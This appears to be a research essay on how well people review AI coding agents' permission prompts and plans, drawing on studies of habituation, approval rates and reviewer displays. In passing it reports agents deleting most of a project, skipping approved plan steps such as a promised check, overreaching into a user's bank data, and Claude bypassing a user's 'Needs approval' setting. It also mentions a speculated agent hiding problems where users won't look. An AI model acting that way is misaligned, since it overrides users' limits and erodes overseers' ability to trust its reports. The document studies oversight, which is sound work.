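People can also bring their habits to a request they have never seen before. For *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed different versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a version looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it without thinking. Polite wording, and buttons that made clear the decision was voluntary, made people less likely to consent. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that software had trained people to accept dialogs of this kind, because they usually couldn't continue otherwise. If they are right, a choir treasurer may not consider even their first AI plan carefully before approving it, because the approval button resembles so many others.

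*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar finding on phones. Android then listed an app's permissions just before installation, and users could accept all of them or cancel. In an online survey of 308 users, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Felt and colleagues also watched 24 people install an app. Four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but didn't look, and ten didn't know it existed. Two of the last ten thought the screen contained legal terms, which they never read.

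Three of the people who knew about the list of permissions said they had stopped looking at it. About 90% of apps showed one, so its presence rarely meant that an app was unusual. One woman stopped worrying about apps that requested her location when she found that many did. This is weak evidence of habituation because it rests on a few people's memories. Reading the list might not have helped much anyway, since only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

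Other experiments have tested whether people notice when a familiar request changes, which is closer to the problem of spotting a dangerous command among routine ones. In one that Vance and colleagues summarise, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had people dismiss the same dialog repeatedly, then changed its message. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a later experiment, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed by about two-thirds.

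### Warnings that people heed

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used records of more than 25 million Firefox and Chrome warnings to measure how people responded to them at home and at work. Until then, browser warnings had a reputation for being useless. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
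| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

So most people heeded five of these six warnings. The first two types are almost always right, while the third is often a false alarm caused by a badly configured site. People may have learned which warnings deserve attention. If so, they may also heed an agent's requests for approval when those requests are rare and usually important.

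The gap between 33.0% and 70.2% shows how much the design can matter, but part of it comes from how often each browser repeated its warnings. Firefox remembered when a user had decided to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one suspect site and visits another nine times. The same behavior would count as clicking through 50% of the warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also blocked some important sites with no option to continue, so its remaining warnings may have been about sites where people had less to lose.

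There were signs of fatigue too. Chrome users clicked through 81.8% of the most common type of identity warning, compared with 57.4% of the rarer warnings about expired certificates. They spent a median of about 1.7 seconds on the common type and 2.7 seconds on the rarer one. Repetition may not be the only reason, because an expired certificate often appears on a site that worked the day before, which could surprise people into looking.

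Technical skill doesn't seem to make people more likely to heed browser warnings. Firefox users on Linux, who are probably more technical than average, clicked through 34.8% of the warnings about fake sites, compared with 8.9% on Windows. The pattern was reversed for Chrome's warnings about malicious software, but it would still be unwise to assume that programmers read warnings more carefully than anyone else.

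Cookie banners are probably the most familiar repeated request, and each one has low stakes. In *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (2019), Machuletz and Böhme found that people who saw a banner with a default button accepted cookies for more purposes than a control group, were worse at recalling what they had chosen, and regretted it more often. Much research on banners has looked for designs that get people to make an active choice. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), for example, tested different notices on 82,890 visitors to a German online shop. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed reducing the number of requests instead, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, people could refuse in one click, sites could not ask again for six months after a refusal, and browsers could send a person's choice to every site automatically.

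### Permission prompts in Claude Code

AI coding agents can produce many more requests than cookie banners do. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of its permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. Neither number shows that people weren't reading, since most of the requests were probably harmless. The rise could mean that users had become less careful, or that the agent had started making better requests. But users do sometimes refuse, and they rejected 39% of plans in the same period that they rejected 3% of prompts.

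Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts, or none. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of people who were using Claude Code from the command line in June 2026 had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. It says 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. In addition, 62% had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

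When the same request keeps recurring, a narrow rule that approves it automatically can be sensible. A programmer who approves the same test command thirty times a day learns nothing from another prompt, and removing it leaves more attention for the others. But a rule that approves every Python program also removes the prompts for dangerous ones.

Anthropic also tested whether people would notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the text had changed.

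The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Its totals also show how often each caught what the other missed:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little protection beyond the check. It let 116 commands through, and testers refused only six of them, about 5%. If they had spotted these as often as they spotted the rest, they would have refused about 17. The commands the check missed also seem to have been harder for people to recognise, although the numbers are small.

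Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say how often they refused harmless requests. If it was 3%, the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts of all kinds, then the gap between their refusal rates for dangerous and harmless requests fell from 14 percentage points to 2, leaving them hardly better than someone refusing requests at random.

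Apparent habituation within the session explains only a small part of the failure, because testers approved five in six of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought the habit from other work, as Böhme and Köpsell's users did, or they may not have understood the commands or cared what happened to a project that wasn't theirs.

### How far to trust the tester study

The last possibility is a serious weakness. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study in which only 20% of people using Firefox heeded a warning about a site's identity. In everyday use, 67% heeded a slightly later version. The wording had changed, but 46% of the laboratory participants said they had clicked through the warning because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. If Anthropic's study underestimates how often people refuse by the same factor, users working on their own projects would refuse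 about 46% of clearly dangerous commands. This adjustment is crude, but even the adjusted rate is well below that of the automated check.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Vance and colleagues followed the same students for three weeks, so their evidence of a decline is stronger, although it doesn't concern AI.

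Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It chose the commands used in the study, and it published the study in the announcement that the automated check would become the default. Such a check should be best at catching "clearly dangerous" commands. It might more easily miss a subtler mistake, like the choir plan's removal of members who owe money.

The company also looked at sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Counting only flagged sessions could also mislead, because if the safety systems flagged more harmless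 sessions in one mode than in the other, that mode would look safer than it was.

For high-stakes changes to systems that customers rely on, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. That may well be right, since people probably pay more attention when they know that a particular action matters, though the tester study didn't measure this.

### What programmers say about permission prompts

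Researchers with no product to promote have found the same tendency, mostly by asking people. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who used AI agents in software work and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permission requests, about a third said they had become less careful over time, a fifth said they approved requests by default, and nearly half said they read requests carefully.

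One interviewee said, "it's asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring." Another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. A third often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. That is time pressure rather than habituation, though the click looks the same in a log.

In the survey, more than three-quarters of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and almost two-thirds said they did so when a request was unexpected. If this is true, average attention could fall even while some people get better at choosing what to read. But people overstate how much they read, as the NameDrop participants did, and those who answer a survey about permissions are probably more interested in them than most people. The testers' record with clearly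 dangerous commands is another reason to doubt the claim.

In an experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on a model to review the actions, and some wrote rules in advance. Of the three methods, the rules blocked the fewest actions that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do. The people who wrote them mostly chose "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was running. People explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when they came up.

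Whether it makes sense to stop reading depends on how often a request is dangerous. Suppose each of an agent's requests takes five seconds to read and one in 1,000 is dangerous. The user then reads for about 83 minutes for every dangerous request. At the treasurer's £15 an hour, that costs about £21, so reading is worthwhile if it would reliably prevent more than £21 of damage. It might not be worthwhile for a programmer whose backups limit the damage.

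But users don't know that the rate is one in 1,000, and their experience is weaker evidence than it feels. After 50 harmless requests in a row, the true rate of dangerous ones could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes about 300 to bring that upper limit down to 1%. The testers' refusals had already fallen to 5% after 50 prompts, which is far too few to justify much confidence.

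### When agents damage files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, examined what happens when approval fails. They collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that had destroyed, corrupted or leaked files, or could have. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the command. (A few reports involved both.)

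In one report, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear up some duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Turning off the protection was understandable while it blocked a legitimate task, but the protection stayed off after the task was over.

The 31 uninformative prompts are a different problem, because reading them carefully would not have helped. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the command does whatever `setup.py` contains, and the user can't learn what that is from the prompt. Some of what looks like habituation may therefore be a reasonable response to prompts that are rarely worth reading.

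These reports can't show how often approval fails. People post about disasters, not about the bad commands they refused, so careful reviewers hardly appear in the data. Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe attacks that would work or flaws that could cause damage. Software limits and the model's mistakes each contributed to more reports than the user's review did. But of the reports that showed whether the files could be recovered, 40% involved a permanent loss, so a single careless approval can do serious harm.

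Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the damage to attention lasts beyond any one session. They draw on what Bainbridge called in 1983 an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able the operator is to step in when something goes wrong. A programmer who approves an agent's commands for a year may become worse at judging them, as well as less inclined to look. They argue from earlier research and don't measure this effect in people who approve agents' actions. But if they are right, a night's rest or a redesigned prompt would restore only some of what the programmer has lost.

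Zhong and colleagues propose asking users for approval less often. They built a file system that holds back all of an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and interrupts only when the agent tries to access something sensitive, such as a password file. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three were still held for the user to accept or reject. The user reviews the changes once at the end instead of dozens of times along the way. After a long session, that review could cover hundreds of files and overload the user again.

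## How well people review AI plans

Reviewing a plan takes one decision at the start instead of dozens along the way, so habituation should harm plan review less than it harms the review of permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw, but only 3% of the permission prompts.

This is fairly good evidence that people engage with plans, but much weaker evidence that they catch the mistakes in them. A user might send back four plans in ten to get clearer wording or an extra test, and still approve a plan that deletes the wrong files.

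### What the 39% leaves open

Anthropic doesn't explain what it counts as a rejection. Users reject a plan by sending the agent back to keep planning, so the figures may include rejections from people who liked the plan but wanted one small change.

The Waypoint experiment shows that reviewers can reject plans often while correcting little of their substance. Across 32 planning sessions, agents presented 76 versions of their plans, and participants sent back 42 of them, or 55%. Yet every session ended with an approved plan. Felder and colleagues sorted the participants' feedback into 137 points. Only 22 corrected or added something the software had to do. Another 28 asked for clarification, 26 asked for tests or other evidence, and 19 asked for changes to how the plan was presented. In seven sessions, the participant raised no points at all.

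Nobody outside Anthropic knows what share of Claude Code's plans are bad, and perhaps nobody inside does either. Suppose that 10 of every 100 plans contain a serious error and users reject 39 of the 100. They might have rejected all ten bad plans and 29 good ones, or 39 good plans and none of the bad ones. A user who rejected 39% of plans at random, without reading them, would stop about four of the ten bad ones, which is a better rate than Anthropic's testers achieved with planted commands.

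The gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure attention alone either. Users switch on plan mode themselves, often for a large or uncertain job, whereas permission prompts appear whether or not they want them. There is also something to improve in almost any plan, but not in a request to run a routine test.

Approval rates also vary between systems. Felder and colleagues cite a study of HULA, a coding system that requires engineers to approve a plan for each file before it writes any code. In everyday use, engineers approved 82% of the plans HULA generated, compared with 61% for Claude Code. The higher rate could mean that the engineers were less careful, that the plans were better, or that revising them was more trouble.

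### Trust in flawed plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm and paying off a credit card, in a simulation where no real money or bookings were at stake. The researchers scored every plan from 1 to 5 so they could tell whether people caught errors. The assistant's original plans were good for three of the tasks and flawed for the other three.

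The experiment had a two-by-two design. About half of the participants could edit the plans, and the others had to use them unchanged. Within each half, some could correct the assistant at every step as it carried out the plan, while others let it run. For each task, all participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right result.

Among the 127 people who saw the plans unchanged, between 3% and 21% distrusted a flawed plan, depending on the task and the group, and between 3% and 19% distrusted a good one. Averaged over the tasks, the rate of distrust was about 13% for both kinds of plan. The two rates would also be about equal if people had distrusted plans at random.

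The table covers the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor the way the assistant carried it out.

| Task | Original plan | Trusted the plan | Assistant got the right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Good | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Good | 87% | 98% |
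| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

Some of this trust was reasonable. The credit card plan worked 78% of the time despite its flaw, so most of the people who trusted it were right about the result. The currency plan failed for a rather technical reason, which was that it put two transactions into one step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so the assistant always left one out. A participant could understand the request and still miss this. Even so, the plan never worked, and nearly nine in ten people trusted it.

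The trip to Japan went wrong in the opposite way. The plan was good, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Even a careful reading of the plan wouldn't have revealed this. People who could correct the assistant as it worked got the right result 22% or 23% of the time, compared with 3% or 6% for those who couldn't.

### When editing makes a plan worse

Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. By that measure they engaged with the plans far more than shoppers do with a licence agreement. But their plans were slightly worse on average. The unedited plans scored 3.8 out of 5, and those from the two groups who could edit scored 3.6 and 3.7.

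Editing helped with the currency plan. Its average score rose from 2.0 to about 2.3, and the assistant got the right result in 10% to 13% of cases instead of never. But editing could only make the good plans worse. For the alarms, the success rate was 89% or 95% in the groups that couldn't edit and 75% or 82% in the groups that could. Participants used the delete button 394 times and the add button 183 times, so some of them probably deleted steps with details that the assistant needed.

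The damage may have been a little larger than reported, because He and colleagues excluded as outliers four people who each produced more than three low-quality plans. But the clumsy editing tools may have caused some of the damage, and participants asked for an undo button. Today's coding agents rewrite a plan when the user asks for a change, which seems safer than direct editing. People also seem to prefer it. Felder and colleagues' participants, using Waypoint, left 56 comments and edited the text directly only twice.

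A bigger limitation is that the assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when the study came out. Current agents write much better plans, so their users will see fewer flawed ones, but the remaining flaws are probably harder to spot than a step with two transactions in it. The experiment can't show how well people would catch those.

He and colleagues suspect that people trusted the flawed plans because the plans looked convincing. All had neatly numbered steps and covered most of the request. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", but admitted that a couple had clearly needed another look.

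### Plans that sound reasonable

People can also prefer a plan that works less well. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), people compared pairs of plans for answering questions, and the researchers checked which plan in each pair helped. For a question about the notable works of the film director Andrew Stanton, one plan was to look up his "major films" and the other was to look up his "biggest box office hit". People preferred the second plan, but users who followed it answered correctly 67% of the time, compared with 100% for the first. Five of them searched for the biggest hit and landed on an irrelevant page about the film *John Carter*.

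These examples show why this mistake is hard to avoid but not how often people make it, because the researchers picked out 129 cases in which most people had preferred the less helpful plan. People could discover the flaw in the Stanton plan only by running the search, because the flaw was in how a search engine would respond to it.

Steps that go beyond the user's request can sound just as sensible. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes the simulated day that Yan's 113 participants supervised. The agent proposed 18 actions, and seven of them went beyond what the user had asked for. One was to read the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. Its purpose is obvious, so a hurried reviewer could approve it without noticing that nobody had given the agent access to the account.

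Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found the same problem when people checked an agent's work after it had finished. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm. In one study, participants used one of three summaries of what an agent had done to judge whether the agent had answered a question correctly.

Participants did worst with a flowchart of the agent's steps, catching 39% of the wrong answers. They caught 52% with a written explanation that linked to the evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This ranking is tentative because the questions differed between the summaries. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had gone about it in a reasonable way. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

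This is a problem for plan approval, because before the work starts a reviewer has little to judge beyond whether the steps look sensible. The choir's plan would easily pass such a test, since a competent assistant would move the list, chase the fees and close the old account.

### Better displays and false confidence

The obvious remedy is to show people the agent's work more clearly. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the best parts of their summaries into a new display. It marked each requirement with a green tick, yellow question mark or red cross, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to supporting screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the new display and four with the old one, which was essentially a long list of steps. Half the answers were wrong.

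The researchers report the results as Hedges' g, an effect size that gives the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A value of about 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Measure | Old display | New display | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Correct judgements overall | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
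| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

With the new display, people found errors faster but judged hardly any more answers correctly, and they were more confident when they were wrong. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy improved only because people rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one.

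These results are very uncertain because the study had only 12 people. The effect on confidence could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to more than double the estimate, and the faster times could be due to chance. The direction is still worrying, because a person who misses an error but feels unsure may check again or keep a backup, and the green ticks could take away that doubt. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so the display showed a tick even when the agent mistakenly reported that it had met a requirement.

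Felder and colleagues' results with Waypoint look rather similar. Fifteen of the 16 participants said the tool helped them better understand what the agent would do. They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan on its own, rating their willingness 3.88 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.38 for the ordinary plan mode. But they did not do reliably better on a short quiz about the plan and the software.

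A three-question quiz with 16 people could easily miss a real improvement, and Waypoint did change what people asked for. With it, they made 20 requests for tests or evidence, compared with six in the ordinary mode, and 15 corrections or additions to what the software should do, compared with seven. They spent less effort on the plan's layout. This is a better use of a reviewer's attention, though it came with more confidence than the quiz scores justified. Nobody had planted errors in the plans, so the experiment can't show whether Waypoint helps people catch more of them.

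### Putting the consequence on the screen

A display can also show reviewers some of what they would otherwise have to work out themselves. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that look harmless until someone connects them with earlier steps, in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and later asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is unremarkable, but sending the file would give the auditor the raw rows, which the user had ruled out.

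Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, which gave 960 decisions. They used one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen:

- a bare prompt with a short description of the action;
- a prompt with the exact details of the action, such as the file and the recipient;
- those details, the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps in order of time;
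- the same facts as the full log, organised around the consequence of approving.

In the invoice example, the consequence screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. It didn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare this information with the original instruction, which appeared at the top.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Difference in refusal rates | Median time |
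|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 37 points | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 47 points | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 55 points | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 62 points | 33.2 seconds |

People can evidently make use of extra information. They approved far fewer unsafe requests with the full log than with the bare prompt, and only slightly fewer safe ones, so they weren't just refusing more of everything. Their scores on questions about the requests also rose, from 57% with the bare prompt to 77% with the log and 82% with the consequence screen.

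The benefit of organising the facts by consequence is less certain. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the consequence screen cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The screen would still be a sensible design if the true effect were small, because people also decided about five seconds faster with it.

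The bare prompt may work better in real use than it did here. It didn't show the user's original instructions, and the volunteers were judging someone else's task. A person who had told the agent an hour earlier to send only the totals might remember that instruction.

Other features of the study probably made people look more careful than they would be at work. Half of the requests were unsafe, so participants had constant reason to stay alert. Even with the bare prompt, they refused 45% of the unsafe requests, over three times the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The types of request differed, but the rarity of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test probably explains part of the gap.

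False alarms also matter more when unsafe requests are rare. If only 20 requests in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, those shown the consequence screen would refuse about 15 of the 20 unsafe requests, but also about 139 of the 980 safe ones. Those shown the bare prompt would refuse nine unsafe requests and about 82 safe ones. In practice, people would probably relax and refuse fewer of both.

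The consequence screen's one clear weakness was with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with the screen and 7 of 30 with the log. These numbers are too small to rule out a benefit, but the choir's plan has this kind of error, because the harm comes from steps 2, 6 and 7 together. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may compress such a chain too much, and that a diagram or a step-by-step explanation might work better.

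*From Review to Reuse* (2026) offers some evidence that diagrams help reviewers. People who saw a finished task as a workflow remembered 94% of the agent's main steps, significantly more than those who saw it as a chat. In one task, the agent had read the existing reviews in a spreadsheet but hadn't used them to check which reviews were new before adding more. This was visible in the workflow as a missing link between the two steps, but it was hard to see from the finished spreadsheet.

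### When the agent departs from the plan

Even a perfect reviewer of plans can approve only what the plan contains. In another study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants could edit the agent's plan, watch it work and take over the browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

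A plan for this task would probably have included a step like "find the ticket prices", which is sound. The agent made the estimate later, when it ran into a problem that neither it nor the user had foreseen. For plan approval to cover such cases, the agent has to ask the user again, which brings back the problems of permission prompts.

Agents also sometimes fail to do what the plan says. Felder and colleagues had coding agents carry out all 32 approved plans and checked 51 specific requests that participants had added to them. The agents fulfilled 42. They fulfilled 31 of 33 with Waypoint, which makes the agent record evidence that it has done each thing, and 11 of 18 with the ordinary plan mode. The two sets of requests differed, so this isn't a fair comparison of the tools, but seven failures in 18 is a lot for changes that a person had asked for and then seen in the plan.

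One participant asked for a check of the finished work against every requirement. The agent wrote the check into its plan, got approval, and never carried it out. In another case, the agent built only the server side of the feature and left out the planned web and mobile changes.

All 32 results still passed the researchers' tests of what the software had to do, as did 16 others in which the agents had worked without a plan. On these tasks, then, the agents didn't need a person to review a plan to get the basic behaviour right. The reviewers mostly added extras, such as more tests or a 30-day limit on keeping deleted bookmarks, and the agents dropped some of them.

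### Why practitioners give up on review

People who work with agents every day say they review the agents' work when they have the time and energy. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of those who answered the questions about oversight said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading an agent's reasoning because they were short of time, tired or faced with too much information. About 40% said they sometimes let an agent run with little active monitoring.

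Time pressure can lead people to skip review altogether. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something said, "I'm not going to read anything." They would let the agent generate the code, test it, and ship it if it worked. Another said that following the agent's reasoning too closely made them someone who maintains AI rather than benefits from it. A third just hoped it would turn out well.

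The habits people form with prompts can carry over to plans. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, one of whom said that, after so many confirmation requests, they had got used to pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" and no longer talked the plan through with the agent. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that if an agent asks for dozens of small permissions, people may also approve its plans out of habit, even if it asks them to approve a plan only once per task.

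Many practitioners move review to another stage rather than abandon it. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 52.3% said they checked the result at the end, and 50.5% set limits before the agent started. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, found a similar mixture. Some worked on the plan with the agent, while others reviewed the finished code or treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct.

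Each of these shortcuts depends on another check being sound. Some of Felder and colleagues' interviewees hurried through plans because they would check the code later, while another barely looked at the code because they had already seen it all in the plan. Either approach could work, but the agent that left out the web and mobile changes would have fooled both someone who read only the plan and someone who trusted the tests.

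People who skip some reviews can also miss errors in the plans they do read, and the two effects multiply. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study caught 13 of 24 wrong answers when they were concentrating and knew that some answers would be wrong. Someone who caught bad plans at that rate, but read only one plan in three, would catch about 18% of them.

Human review can still help because a person may know something the agent doesn't. Another of Felder and colleagues' interviewees had received a plan that depended on a network connection the company's systems didn't allow. The rule was in another team's internal wiki, and the agent hadn't found it. A different interviewee said that some constraints exist only "in someone's head". An automated checker that sees the same files as the agent would miss these too. The choir's treasurer might know, for instance, that several members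 pay in cash at rehearsals and that nobody has entered this year's payments in the spreadsheet. The treasurer could then prevent the choir from dropping members who have paid, but only if the plan makes clear that the agent is relying on the spreadsheet and the treasurer reads that far.

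## Whether the comparison between terms and plans holds

The plan describes how the treasurer will get what they asked for. This gives the treasurer a reason to read that far, which a customer facing terms of service doesn't have. The difference is a problem for the third premise of the argument from terms to plans, that plan approval shares the features that make people skip terms. Plans can be long, dense and frequent, as terms are. But terms also do little to help readers reach their goals, and readers can't negotiate them. They rarely matter, and only later. Their writers' interests oppose the readers', they are much the same every time, and they use specialist language. Plans have some of these features to a much greater degree than others.

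### What a reader stands to gain

A plan affects what the user gets, because the agent works from it, whereas someone who wants a gym trial gets it whether or not they read the terms. Felder and colleagues cite a study of 16,991 runs by programming agents, in which suitable plans helped the agents fix problems, but agents with poor plans did worse than those with no plan. So users have a selfish reason to read plans, or at least the parts about what they asked for. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found developers setting goals with the agent before it started, because agents working alone often filled the gaps in a request badly.

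Users who have just typed a request may feel, often rightly, that they already know what the plan contains. But people seem to take this into account when deciding whether to plan. Felder and colleagues' interviewees often sent small changes straight to the agent and did more planning for large features, unfamiliar systems and sensitive components. People who ask for a plan therefore tend to have a reason to read it. A safety scheme that required a plan for every task would lose this advantage, because many plans would be for jobs the user would have left to the agent.

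Most consumers know that they can't negotiate better terms, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ points out, so a customer who reads a bad clause can only accept it or leave. Users of AI agents, however, can get a plan changed. In the Waypoint experiment, participants gave 127 pieces of feedback on the content of plans. The agents worked 111 of them into the accepted plan, answered 14 without changing the plan, and ignored two. We would therefore expect people to object to problems they find, and to look harder for them because objecting works.

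Objecting still takes effort, since the user has to explain the problem, wait, and read the new version. One of Felder and colleagues' interviewees let the agent try to revise the plan once before editing it by hand, and another complained of "quite a lot of work" when the agent failed to apply changes. This effort could discourage people from raising small points. It seems less likely to stop them from objecting to a plan that would produce the wrong thing, because they would have to repair the result if they approved it.

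Terms usually matter only in a dispute, which most customers never have, so people can skip them for decades without learning whether that was wise. But an agent's work is often ready within minutes or hours. If it is wrong, the user can connect the mistake to the plan and read the next plan more carefully.

However, this lesson covers only visible mistakes. If the agent builds the wrong page, the user sees it at once. If it also makes a folder of customer records public, the user may find out a year later or never. And if the results look good, people learn from the quick feedback that they needn't read the plan. Felder and colleagues cite research that followed reviewers over time. As the reviewers saw more code changes written by agents, they approved more often and left fewer comments on individual lines. The agents may have earned that trust, but the reviewers may equally have been paying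 less attention.

### Who writes the text, and how

Companies write terms largely to protect themselves, whereas an agent writes a plan to carry out the user's request and normally gains nothing by hiding a bad step in it. It isn't clear that this difference makes people more likely to read plans. People have less reason to check a text from someone on their side, and some of Plaut and Bartlett's students gave a seller's good reputation as a reason for not reading its terms.

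The agent's interests, or those of the company behind it, may also differ from the user's. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which tired users approve plans that sound fluent, developers count those approvals as successes, and training then favours confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. An agent that could predict which parts of a plan its user won't inspect might even put the problem in one of them. Jenkins and colleagues add that advertisers, platforms and the makers of an agent's tools can influence its behaviour through contracts and default settings. The choir's agent might, for example, favour a mailing service that pays for referrals.

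Companies also benefit from interrupting users less while still appearing to give them control. In *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner report that the Claude chatbot sometimes let a second AI model decide about actions that the user had set to "Needs approval". Claude created an email draft this way without telling the user. An email draft can do little harm. Mitchell and colleagues predict their loop but don't test it on plans. Companies also have a reason to resist the loop, since customers will leave if attractive plans keep producing bad work, but this applies only to failures that customers notice.

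Plans vary with the task, so people have less reason to assume that they already know what is in them. But the screen around the plan hardly varies, and people may respond to the screen before they look at the text. Scientific American's *Electronic Contracts and the Illusion of Consent* argues that people behave in much the same way across contracts with very different parties and consequences, because clicking to agree has become automatic. If so, people could approve a new plan just as automatically. The app-store experiment found that variety slows such habits but doesn't prevent them.

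The last feature, specialist language, probably matters less than it seems. *Consumers Can't Understand the Online Contracts They "Agree" To. Now What?* (2019), a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the law presumes consumers have read contracts that many of them can't understand. But very few of Plaut and Bartlett's students gave difficult language as their reason for not reading. Plain language in plans may therefore do little to get people to start reading, but more to help those who do. A programmer can follow a plan full of file names, but the treasurer couldn't. The treasurer can at least ask the agent what a step means, which isn't possible with a page of terms, although if the agent has misunderstood the task, even a clear explanation will repeat the mistake.

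### Four plans

Some plans resemble terms of service more than others. The table compares four invented plans with terms of service, and "yes" means that the plan is like the terms in that respect.

| Feature of terms | Kitchen refit | 200th file migration | 400-step project | Repeated safety text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't help the reader reach a goal | No | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Can't be negotiated | No | No | No | Usually |
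| Matters rarely and late | Partly | Rarely, but often soon | Partly | Yes |
| Author's interests oppose the reader's | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly | Partly |
| Much the same every time | No | Yes | No | Yes |
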